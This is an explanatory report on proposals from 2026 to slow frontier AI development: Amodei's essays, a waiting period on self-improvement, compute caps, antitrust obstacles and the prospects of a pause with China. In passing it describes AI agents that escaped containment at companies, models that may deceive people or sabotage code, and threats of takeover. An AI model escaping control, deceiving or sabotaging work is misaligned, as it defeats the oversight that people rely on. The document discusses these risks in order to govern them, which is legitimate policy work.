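The Enron comparison also suggests a different lesson from the one Karpf draws, which is that a law forcing every AI company to admit evaluators could fail if each company picked its own. American law already required Enron to have its accounts audited, and the government could punish auditors who broke the rules. The arrangement failed partly because Enron chose Arthur Andersen and paid it very well. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, covers its costs mainly by charging them fees, but a bank can't choose or dismiss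 its examiners. An AI supervisor that worked like this could pay competitive salaries without depending on any single company's goodwill.

Karpf's other charge is that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic was preparing to list its shares on the stock market and, he notes, boasting of a total potential market of $30 trillion. It had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was beating OpenAI. He suspects that each proposal helps Anthropic and that the company will revise any that starts to hinder it.

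An equal slowdown would suit the company in front, since its rivals would have a harder time overtaking it. That doesn't make the slowdown a bad idea, but Amodei's support for one is weaker evidence of sacrifice than it looks. A stock market listing also brings in shareholders who expect growth, and a company that has just promised them a share of $30 trillion will find it harder to hold back a profitable model. But securities law punishes companies that mislead investors, so once Anthropic describes its safety practices in documents for shareholders, an evaluator's report that contradicts them could become expensive. The law does this to protect shareholders, however, rather than people whom a model might harm.

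Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, supported Karpf's position because it would have let evaluators certify themselves. In November Amodei moved towards that position. His second essay on pacing proposed principles for AI legislation and described the voluntary steps Anthropic was taking towards them in the meantime. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, numbers five principles, the third of which is embedded evaluators with employee-like access.

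A legal duty would stop Anthropic from dismissing the evaluators when they became inconvenient, which answers the strongest part of Gyges's complaint. It would also bind companies that had never volunteered. How well it worked would depend on who chose the evaluators, who paid them and what the government did with their findings.

### Coordination and antitrust law

Under the September plan, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". This coordination is the part of the plan that would change the pace of development, since evaluators alone would not slow it. Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need the government's support.

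The difficulty is the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. Section 1 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may decide on its own to delay a better product, but if it agrees with its rivals that they will all do so, customers lose the benefit of competition, as they do when oil producers agree to pump less. Good intentions may not protect such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In June, Felstead (2026) had warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the kind of verified pause Anthropic was then discussing.

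ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that Amodei thought the government should mediate the companies' discussions "or at least enable" them. The government wouldn't have to take part, but it would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to start work.

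Within a week, on 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions filed a class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claimed that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that subscribers would get less for their money. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the case relies almost entirely on executives' public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption. A day later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

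They also argue that Amodei showed he understood the legal risk when he wrote that the companies needed a waiver, and that the companies showed intent by going ahead without one. They don't claim that anyone's fears about safety are fake.

The plaintiffs' case is weak on what the companies agreed to. The public statements show that several executives thought slower progress would be good and that two companies planned to admit outside evaluators, but not that anyone had settled on a slower rate. The plaintiffs' argument becomes much stronger if the companies later adopt a common limit, which is what Amodei was proposing. A company's lawyers would therefore have good reason to keep its executives from discussing such a limit until a court or Congress had made it legally safe to do so.

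Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so that they could coordinate a slowdown. The administration called the request "moat-digging" because it suspected the companies of trying to shield themselves from competitors. Critics of the industry, who rarely agree with the administration, agreed with it on this. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse" and proposed another way to structure safety talks until Washington had better leadership.

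The suspicion is reasonable, because four companies with a broad exemption could agree to slow their research and, in the same meeting, to raise their prices or shut out a newcomer. Amodei had asked for something narrower, but a waiver that covers only conversations about safety may be too narrow for his purpose. It would let companies exchange warnings about dangerous behaviour and agree on how to test for it, though it might not let them agree on how much to slow down.

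Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the argument over a waiver has made the law look more restrictive than it is. Miller says companies already have several legal routes to joint safety work, with different degrees of protection and government oversight. These routes are encouraging for shared standards, incident reports and evaluators, but it is less clear that they help with a joint limit on progress, the hardest form of coordination to distinguish from a cartel.

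Congress could avoid most of this trouble by setting the limit itself. Companies that slow down because a statute requires it haven't agreed with one another to do so, so they don't need a waiver. The plaintiffs more or less concede this when they point out that no agency had compelled the companies to act.

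## November 2026, a speed limit on self-improvement and a delayed model

On 30 November 2026, eleven weeks after he called on the industry to slow down, Amodei outlined a law that would require it to. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* also announced steps Anthropic was taking without a law, including delaying its next model. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thought that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI would bring great benefits, and that people could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe they could not. That promise is hard to test, since the company would judge for itself when the evidence had changed.

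### Five principles for a federal law

According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It would have five main elements:

1. Companies assess the risks of a new frontier model each time they begin to train it or to use it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents involving it.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test the model. The government can block its training, internal use or release if it poses an unacceptable risk to the public.
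3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has already begun to do.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement. A company has to wait before it can use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
5. Models that reach certain capability thresholds can't go ahead unless safety and security have improved to match.

This is much tougher than the draft bill that leaked six weeks earlier, which let evaluators certify themselves and left it to a court to block a model. Unlike Amodei's June proposal, it also covers how a company uses a model internally.

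Amodei wanted blocking decisions to follow a defined administrative process so that they would not be arbitrary or secret. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, quotes much of the plan and doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so young. He still supports the power to block, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

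In most areas, federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed. Companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had followed every rule. Mowshowitz, who had attacked the October draft, strongly agreed with Amodei on both points. He thinks liability is vital but can't keep AI safe on its own, because a company's incentives don't match the public's.

The proposal came at a promising time in Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Democrats were about to take control of both houses in January and that their leaders had called for a bill, though the White House might resist one. OpenAI also called for guardrails the same day, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. But Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate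 AI*, wrote in the conservative magazine National Review that Amodei's proposals had met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

### The waiting period

Amodei describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum and argues that people are wrong to treat it as something a company either does or doesn't do. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to write code that filters training data, or to make their chips' calculations more efficient. At the other end, which he calls "full RSI", models build their successors without people. He says that no AI can do this yet, that one may soon be able to, and that any company that tried it would be acting dangerously.

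The waiting period avoids having to define how much help from AI is too much, because it regulates when a company may use a new model for AI research, whatever the model does. A ban on all use of AI in AI research would outlaw using it even for routine programming. A ban on only full recursive self-improvement would be easy to evade, because a company could keep a few engineers nominally in charge.

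Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March and the wait is 60 days. Until 30 April its researchers have to keep using the previous model to develop the next generation. They can spend those weeks testing the new model, and if they find that it deceives people or sabotages code, they can deal with the problem before the model has helped to build anything. Amodei suggests starting with 60 to 90 days and letting a qualified agency increase this substantially. He compares the wait to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction from running away.

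Parekh thinks Amodei is the first head of a frontier company to ask for a government limit of this kind. Safety researchers were already discussing the idea. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had suggested that companies should do AI research only with models at least nine months old.

Much would depend on which models have to wait. Amodei's wording covers models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could try to avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none of which looks significant on its own. After five successive models, each 5% better than the one before, the total gain would be about 28%.

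annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong from earlier in November, offers a solution. Regulators would compare each new model with the last one to complete its wait, so small gains would eventually add up and trigger another. The clock would start when the developer files a "hash" with an auditor. This is a short code computed from the model's exact parameters, which lets the auditor confirm later that the company is using the same model it filed. Until the wait ends, the company could use the model only for safety testing. The period might start at 10 days and rise to 90, and an auditor could allow early use in an emergency, for example to counter a harmful model that was already causing damage.

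The company could keep training during the wait. annawang decided against stopping training too, partly because developers would then submit fewer versions for testing. A halt could also create an "overhang", in which methods improve while training is paused and capabilities jump when it resumes.

### What Anthropic did without a law

Anthropic took several steps of its own, which Parekh says Amodei presented as experiments rather than permanent commitments:

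- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security work.
- It moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment.
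- It had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others were now following, including several of its most senior capability leads.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, which are programs that detect attempts at misuse.
- It set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems.

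Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay in pretraining and that the company would extend the delay if safety work was going badly in January. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

Anthropic had reason to work on security. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) mentions "embarrassing security incidents" at AI companies, including one in October in which researchers from a cybersecurity start-up got inside Anthropic.

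These measures would slow different things. Pausing general releases mainly affects customers. Moving staff from capability work to safety work probably partly serves both of Amodei's aims for a slowdown. Only the 14-day wait acts directly on the feedback loop. Anthropic decides which of its models "advance the frontier" and must therefore wait, although its embedded evaluators could in principle check that decision.

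Amodei was asking the government for a wait at least four times as long as the one he had adopted. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributed the difference to pressure from investors, who want new models quickly. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who thinks AI may well kill everyone, was harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposed that six more generations of Claude would lead to a model nobody could stop. If all progress halted during each 14-day wait, humanity would gain 84 days. He argued that a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

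That principle is persuasive only if a delay at Anthropic would delay the disaster, rather than just change which company causes it. The objection applies less to extending the 14 days to 20 or 30, since that would do little harm to Anthropic's competitive position. Amodei allowed for such an extension when he said the period might grow.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% to $98.85 in early trading after the announcement, having dipped below their initial price of $83 the week before. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported this alongside mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once the company's closest ally. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that a public company can announce a delay of this size without its share price falling.

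### How much time the waits would gain

The AI Futures Project has a mathematical model of how quickly AI would advance as it does more of the research on its own successors. Lifland used it to estimate how much a waiting period would delay two milestones: AI that matches the best human researchers and so fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Wait before a new model can help with AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
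|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

Lifland assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only significant improvements, so the real delay could be shorter. The estimates for a 14-day wait depend on the company keeping to it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement. All the figures are medians from wide distributions, and Lifland describes them as highly uncertain.

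Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model for a later milestone, superintelligence. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The longer delay is about a third of a year, less than the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped in September that pacing would gain. If the delay kept growing at the rate these two results imply, delaying superintelligence by a year would require a company to wait about six months before using each new model. An agency with the power to lengthen the wait could require that, but the rule would be very different from the one Amodei suggests starting with.

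Forecasts differ on when AI will outperform top experts. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median forecast as July 2027, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would move it to around the end of that year. His own version of the model gives February 2029. He assumes that AI is slow to learn to judge whether a result that scores well in an experiment is useful in the real world, because this skill is hard to measure and therefore hard to train. If models improve more slowly, a two-month-old model is closer in ability to the newest one, so each wait slows research less, but the rule is in force for longer before AI becomes dangerous.

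### What a wait could cost the leader

A simple example gives an upper limit on how much the waits could delay a company. Suppose a leading company trains four new frontier models a year, makes no progress during each wait, and starts six months ahead of a rival that doesn't slow down. Waits of 14 days would delay the leader by at most 56 days a year. It would still be about four months ahead after one year, and it would take more than three years to lose its lead. Waits of 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range, would delay it by at most 300 days a year. The leader would lose its advantage during the third wait and finish the year nearly four months behind.

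The modelled delays are much smaller because research doesn't stop during a wait. The company goes back to its previous model, which is only slightly worse. METR found in November that help from AI was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, so even without any of that help, the company's models would still improve at about half the speed.

As an invented example, suppose a company's newest model makes research 2 times as fast as people working alone, and its predecessor makes it 1.8 times as fast. Having to use the predecessor during a waiting period slows the company's research by 10%, so a year's work takes about 13 months. Later, when models are improving faster, the newest might speed research up tenfold and its predecessor only sixfold. The same wait then slows research by 40%, and a year's work takes 20 months. A waiting period therefore has little effect while self-improvement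 is slow and a large one when it is fast, which is what Amodei wants from a control rod. This pattern also helps explain why Lifland finds a longer delay for white-collar work, the later milestone, than for AI research.

Even the modelled delays are large compared with the American lead over China, which, according to Parekh, Amodei puts at rarely more than six to twelve months. If only American companies slowed down, a wait of 60 to 90 days would cut that lead by 3.5 to 5 months by the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work. A six-month lead would shrink to between 1 and 2.5 months, and a twelve-month lead to between 7 and 8.5 months.

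There are two arguments that the loss would be smaller. Lifland and colleagues expect China to slow down too, because its companies would have less American work to copy. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times China's AI compute, not a research lead of a few months.

Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining gains the least time. Lifland estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic continues its other research in the meantime, so when pretraining starts in January it can use what its staff have learned since November. Amodei's description of the delay as very substantial is still consistent with this estimate, because customers may get the next model six weeks late and competitors can use that time to win business.

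That doesn't make the delay pointless either. Anthropic wanted the six weeks to work on security and alignment before starting a particular model. Two or three days is a fair measure of how much time the delay gives everyone else to prepare, but a poor measure of Anthropic's work.

### Compute caps or capability thresholds

The fifth principle deals most directly with pace, and the AI Futures Project thinks it is the wrong approach. Amodei would let developers move quickly until a model reached a dangerous level of ability, then require them to wait until their safeguards were good enough. The group would rather immediately limit how much compute companies use to make AI more capable.

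*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) explains how such a cap could work. A company records every job that runs on its chips, including who started it, which type of chip it used and how long it ran. The company sorts the jobs into categories and publishes each category's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor checks the figures. In the paper's example, 64% of a company's compute goes to capability research, 19% to serving customers and 4% to other research, including safety. Most of the rest is used for safeguards or sits idle. After the reallocation, capability research gets 19%, serving customers 51% and other research 11%.

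They estimate that a cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year, far longer than Amodei's waiting period would. They still doubt that the cap would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

A cap set as a share of compute weakens as the company grows. Cutting research's share from 64% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of about 4.3. But the group's model assumes total compute grows about 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, 15% of the total would match the original amount of research compute after about 17 months. Westover suggests a stricter version that fixes the limit at 10% of what companies spend at the end of 2026, so it wouldn't rise as they bought more chips.

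The other difficulty is classification, because Larsen and Dean admit that nobody can define capability research precisely. Work that teaches a model to follow instructions reliably may make it both safer and more useful, and they would count it towards the cap. Companies would have an incentive to label such projects as safety work. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) estimate that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all its compute, a company under a 15% cap might be using 21% for capability research.

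Amodei's waiting period would need many of the same verification measures. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a company could evade almost any restriction on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. To check whether a new model is secretly helping to build the next one, an inspector would have to account for all the compute.

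Westover gives three arguments against relying on thresholds or on "safety cases", which are written arguments that a model won't cause harm or escape human control. Waiting for the threshold is like driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, even though the brakes may work less well than expected. Waiting also doesn't address theft, since a stolen model can be dangerous even if its developer never deploys it. And a promise to stop later is less convincing to other companies and countries than slowing down now.

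His deeper objection is that nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue. They might approve models they should block, and companies could then carry on as before with official approval. Westover also sees a risk that an inconclusive safety case could delay a company for so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first.

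Unlike a cap, thresholds depend on what a model can do, so they don't slow harmless work, and they give a company a reason to finish its safety research early. A cap restricts careful and careless companies equally, and a model trained under it can still be dangerous. But it requires no judgement about any particular model, so it can take effect before the science of risk assessment has matured. Governments could also use a cap to slow research immediately and thresholds to decide what happens to individual models.

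In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) of the AI Futures Project judge compute caps to be about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. They would prefer to combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a waiting period does more in the long run. They disagree with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who would rather block the internal use of new models than reallocate compute. They also think the choice is close enough that campaigners should back whichever has the better political chances. After Amodei's essay, that may well be the waiting period.

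*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economics paper, questions how much it matters to cut the compute used for capability research. It models a company that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving compute from customers to safety research early on lowers it to 51%. If the chance is 25%, the same shift lowers it to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research.

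This would be convenient for AI companies, which could keep their pace and sell less. But Gan's regulator also limits how long any new capability can be delayed, so the model rules out the very long slowdowns that Lifland thinks are necessary. Even the model's best result leaves a catastrophe more likely than not in the pessimistic case.

### Whether careful engineering is enough

Mowshowitz's objection to what he calls Amodei's "operational excellence" theory of alignment is more basic than any objection to the length of the wait. The theory is that AI will turn out well if developers do their jobs properly and are moderately cautious. Amodei writes that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small", and Mowshowitz complains that he asserts this instead of arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that carelessness makes AI more dangerous and that safeguards solve most of the problems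 with today's systems, but he doesn't accept that the same methods will be enough for superintelligence.

How much to expect from Amodei's plan depends on this disagreement. If the danger comes mainly from poor security, rushed tests and weak monitoring, then 100 more people and a few extra months could greatly reduce it. If researchers still lack the basic knowledge to control something much smarter than themselves, even a well-run company might end up causing the same disaster. Lifland is closer to this second view, and would pause AI research first and then negotiate with China. The recent accidents fit both views, because companies failed to contain their models and the models then acted recklessly.

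Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe in operational excellence, because nothing else would justify the Race to the Top. By building frontier models, Anthropic pushes its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their safety practices. This is worthwhile if the best practices are adequate, but Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's "woefully inadequate". He also doubts Amodei's evidence from recruitment. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise one of its safety practices whatever their real reason for joining, and other companies may then overestimate how much applicants care about it. He concedes that the effects are usually good.

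Amodei admits in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to race so hard. If Anthropic could influence its rivals from second place, it could wait longer than 14 days and, even if OpenAI or Google overtook it, keep some of the influence that Amodei gives as a reason for staying ahead.

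## Beijing's reply, and a pause only if China joins

The law Amodei proposed in November would bind only companies that an American government can regulate. To reach everyone else, he had proposed in the third step of his September essay that the United States and other democracies coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". He thought some of his steps might be much harder than others, and this one is plainly the hardest.

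### What he would negotiate and what he would withhold

Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its own AI safe. If the two countries were level, he said, the United States would have to worry both that China's AI was unsafe and that China would use it to dominate everyone else. He called this "a very bad dilemma where there are no options".

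In the September essay, Amodei makes the same idea a rule. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes him as saying that any slowdown by American companies is "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If the companies slow down by more than that, Amodei expects Chinese projects to pull ahead. Those projects might then lose control of their AI or, if they kept control, could use it to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

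Amodei would therefore keep restricting China while talking to it. He supports blocking sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cracking down on smuggling, remote access and unauthorised distillation, and improving security at AI companies. He predicted that these measures, if done well, would significantly widen the American lead over the next three to five years, when he expects AI to matter most geopolitically.

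Geoffrey Douglas, writing in the conservative Patriot Post, reports that Amodei would accept an agreement that is either highly verifiable or so narrow that cheating would not be catastrophic. A country that secretly broke a broad agreement could dramatically tilt the balance of power, so a promise alone offers little assurance. Amodei told CBS he thought the United States and China could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons, because "even the Chinese don't want that".

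A rule that AI models must refuse to help terrorists make a virus would pass the second test, because each government gains from enforcing it at home, whatever the other does. A ban on governments' own weapons programmes is much harder to trust. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspections, and ran an enormous secret programme for years afterwards. A limit on frontier research is harder still to trust, since a government gains most from cheating when the other side complies. Such a limit would need the first kind of agreement, with strong verification.

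Douglas doubts that arms control offers any guide here because, he argues, a nuclear warhead has one purpose, while the same AI system can do both peaceful and military work. That makes it harder to decide what to ban, but negotiators have reached agreements before when they could monitor only some of the activity. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. The arms race continued, but the treaty ended most of the fallout from testing.

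### What Beijing said

Amodei's essay appeared on Saturday, and the Chinese foreign ministry responded on Monday, 14 September. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) quotes the spokesman, Guo Jiakun: "Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance". He added that this served no one's interest. In these remarks he objected to hostility without accepting or rejecting a slowdown.

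The commerce ministry's position is less clear. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that the ministry treated the essay as more evidence of an American drive for "technological hegemony", and cites the Global Times article *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). But that article dates the ministry's statement to a few days before the essay came out. The ministry was responding to American accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale, which it said had no basis in fact or law. It was therefore probably talking about Washington, not Amodei.

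State media went further than either ministry. A Global Times editorial called the essay containment in disguise and a Cold War playbook for AI governance. Its reporters counted 12 mentions of China in the essay and interviewed three Chinese experts. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, said Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheap Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said that when an AI company persuades people its technology will decide the fate of nations, it becomes "strategic infrastructure" and its valuation rises.

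The three experts Global Times chose all found fault. Two of them made a point about commercial motives that American critics had also made. Xiang's charge is more interesting, but a country can compete with a rival and negotiate with it at the same time. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc throughout the Cold War, including in 1972, when Washington and Moscow signed their first limits on nuclear missiles. Moscow accepted those limits because they left the two sides roughly equal. Amodei wants both an agreement and a growing American lead, and he doesn't explain why China would sign on those terms.

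Some Western readers also thought Amodei's language would spoil the negotiations he was asking for. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter from a freelance policy adviser, calls it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after describing it as "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The adviser cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, but concedes that the study did not test political leaders. Shultz objects to Amodei's assumption that Chinese developers would run alignment risks, for which Shultz says he offers no evidence, and to his assumption that American companies are "carefully preventing" those risks.

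Some evidence supports the first assumption, since few leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. The second is very hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. Amodei's main example of AI going wrong is a swarm of agents that escaped from OpenAI, and he says similar incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why the country where these accidents happened should be trusted to keep the lead.

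### The post of 6 December

On 30 November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Six days later he described on X the conditions under which he would support a pause. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, summarises the condition as a verifiable global freeze that includes China. Amodei still opposed a pause by the United States alone. According to AsiaOne, he called the chances of China joining "very low" and added, "but we should try". He thought a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety and alignment.

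The first half of the November phrase fits easily with this. "Infeasible" and "very low" are close in meaning, and an unlikely agreement can still be worth pursuing if it is valuable enough. Diplomats could seek one without delaying any company's work. If the chance were 3%, a figure Amodei did not give, the expected delay from an 18-month pause would be about 16 days. Lifland thinks Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by roughly as much.

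"Undesirable" is harder to explain. One of the reasons Amodei gave in November, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, disappears if China stops too. But AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely count just as much against a global pause as against an American one, since either could delay a cure that patients are waiting for. So either Amodei meant in November that a pause by democracies alone was undesirable, or he had an indefinite halt in mind, or he changed his mind within a week. The first explanation is the most likely, since he listed authoritarian states first among his reasons. But his sentence included no such limit, so readers were right to take it as a rejection of every pause.

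The change since January is larger. He wrote then that he didn't see how anyone could convince authoritarian countries to stop, and concluded that democracies should rely on denying them chips. By December he still thought persuasion would probably fail, but he no longer saw that as a reason not to try.

He promised that a pause would provide a year or two, the same amount he had promised from pacing in September. But inspectors can check a pause more easily than pacing, which is an advantage when governments distrust each other. They might be able to confirm that a data centre is no longer training a frontier model, but to confirm that a company is improving its models at half speed, they would need to know how fast it would otherwise have improved them.

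### A slowdown without a treaty

Amodei thinks a more realistic outcome is one that needs no agreement. Advanced democracies would slow down while constraining China through security measures and export controls, and China would limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party.

This could gain a good deal of time. If American companies had a six-month lead and China kept going at full speed, China would make 24 months of progress over the next two years, measured at today's speed. American companies could make only 18 and finish level. If China ran at two-thirds speed, it would make 16 months of progress. American companies could then make 10 and finish level, or make 16 and keep their whole lead.

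The Party does have reasons for restraint. It depends on controlling information and organisations, and an AI system that is cleverer than its officials and that nobody can reliably control would endanger any such government. In September, Bauschard complained that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control, yet assumes the same AI will obey the Chinese state. This was only partly fair, since Amodei had listed loss of control as the first danger of a Chinese lead. But he had not said that Chinese leaders might see this danger for themselves. He added that in December, which brought him closer to Bauschard's position.

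But fear for its own power could lead the Party to restrict what the public can use rather than what laboratories can build. Censors can block a model that talks too freely while military and corporate laboratories go on building better ones. Such rules would protect the Party but hardly slow the development of the most advanced models. American companies would also have to find out whether China had really slowed before they risked using the extra time. Because an informal slowdown has no inspectors, they would see only the models that Chinese companies released and have to guess at the rest.

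### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

The AI Futures Project would do things in the opposite order. Lifland wants a slowdown far longer than the American lead, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. The group's plan has three stages:

1. The United States pauses AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious.
2. It tries very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.
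3. If the talks fail, and only if the Party seems determined to race to superintelligence whatever happens, American companies resume as slowly as they can without losing to China. Meanwhile the United States uses other means to slow China down.

Amodei's objection to a unilateral pause is strongest against one that continues regardless of what China does, but this plan includes a way to end the pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a similar idea for a single company. The company would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, and move the staff who work on them to alignment and products. If nobody followed, it would resume training. Irving argues that one company can do this more easily than a group can agree on a joint pause, because it can define the pause to fit its own teams and then work with others to adapt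 the definition.

Irving also disputes that a promise to pause *if* others do is easier to ask for. A company that makes such a promise has to act on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing and why, which companies rarely do. Amodei's condition that China join has the same problem. China might announce a freeze but admit inspectors to only some sites. Somebody would then have to decide whether it had joined, and a great deal of money would depend on that decision.

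The nuclear test ban offers some support for moving first. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere so long as other states did not, and less than two months later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty. However, they had already been negotiating for about five years, and each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests. An earlier pause without a treaty, which all three had begun by late 1958, ended when the Soviet Union abruptly started a huge series of tests in September 1961.

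The plan's weak point is how little time it leaves for negotiation. The talks that produced the 1972 missile limits lasted two and a half years. If the American lead is about six months and China keeps its speed, a pause can't last through negotiations nearly that long, and Chinese officials could stall. A pause of two or three months would give up less of the lead and might still be a convincing signal, because companies would be sacrificing something valuable. Negotiators would have longer if Chinese companies slowed down for lack of American work to copy, but nobody has tested that.

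A short pause would at least provide some evidence about whether China would join. Amodei thinks the chance is very low, while the AI Futures Project thinks it is worth organising American policy around. Neither can point to a time when anyone made China a serious offer.

### How inspectors could check a pause

Lifland gives two examples of the deal he has in mind. One is Plan A, the scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2040. The other is Plan S, a proposed treaty from November 2025 with a draft text and a commentary that relates its articles to existing agreements. Under Plan S, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops the development of superintelligence until people can build it safely, while leaving existing AI services in use. Its drafters admit that it would cost industry and financial markets a lot.

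The treaty's verification would start with governments tracking AI chips and gathering them into declared data centres, where inspectors could check how they were being used. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in such a centre. The treaty would also ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed. At normal efficiency, an owner who kept 16 H100s outside the declared centres would need about five years to carry out a forbidden run.

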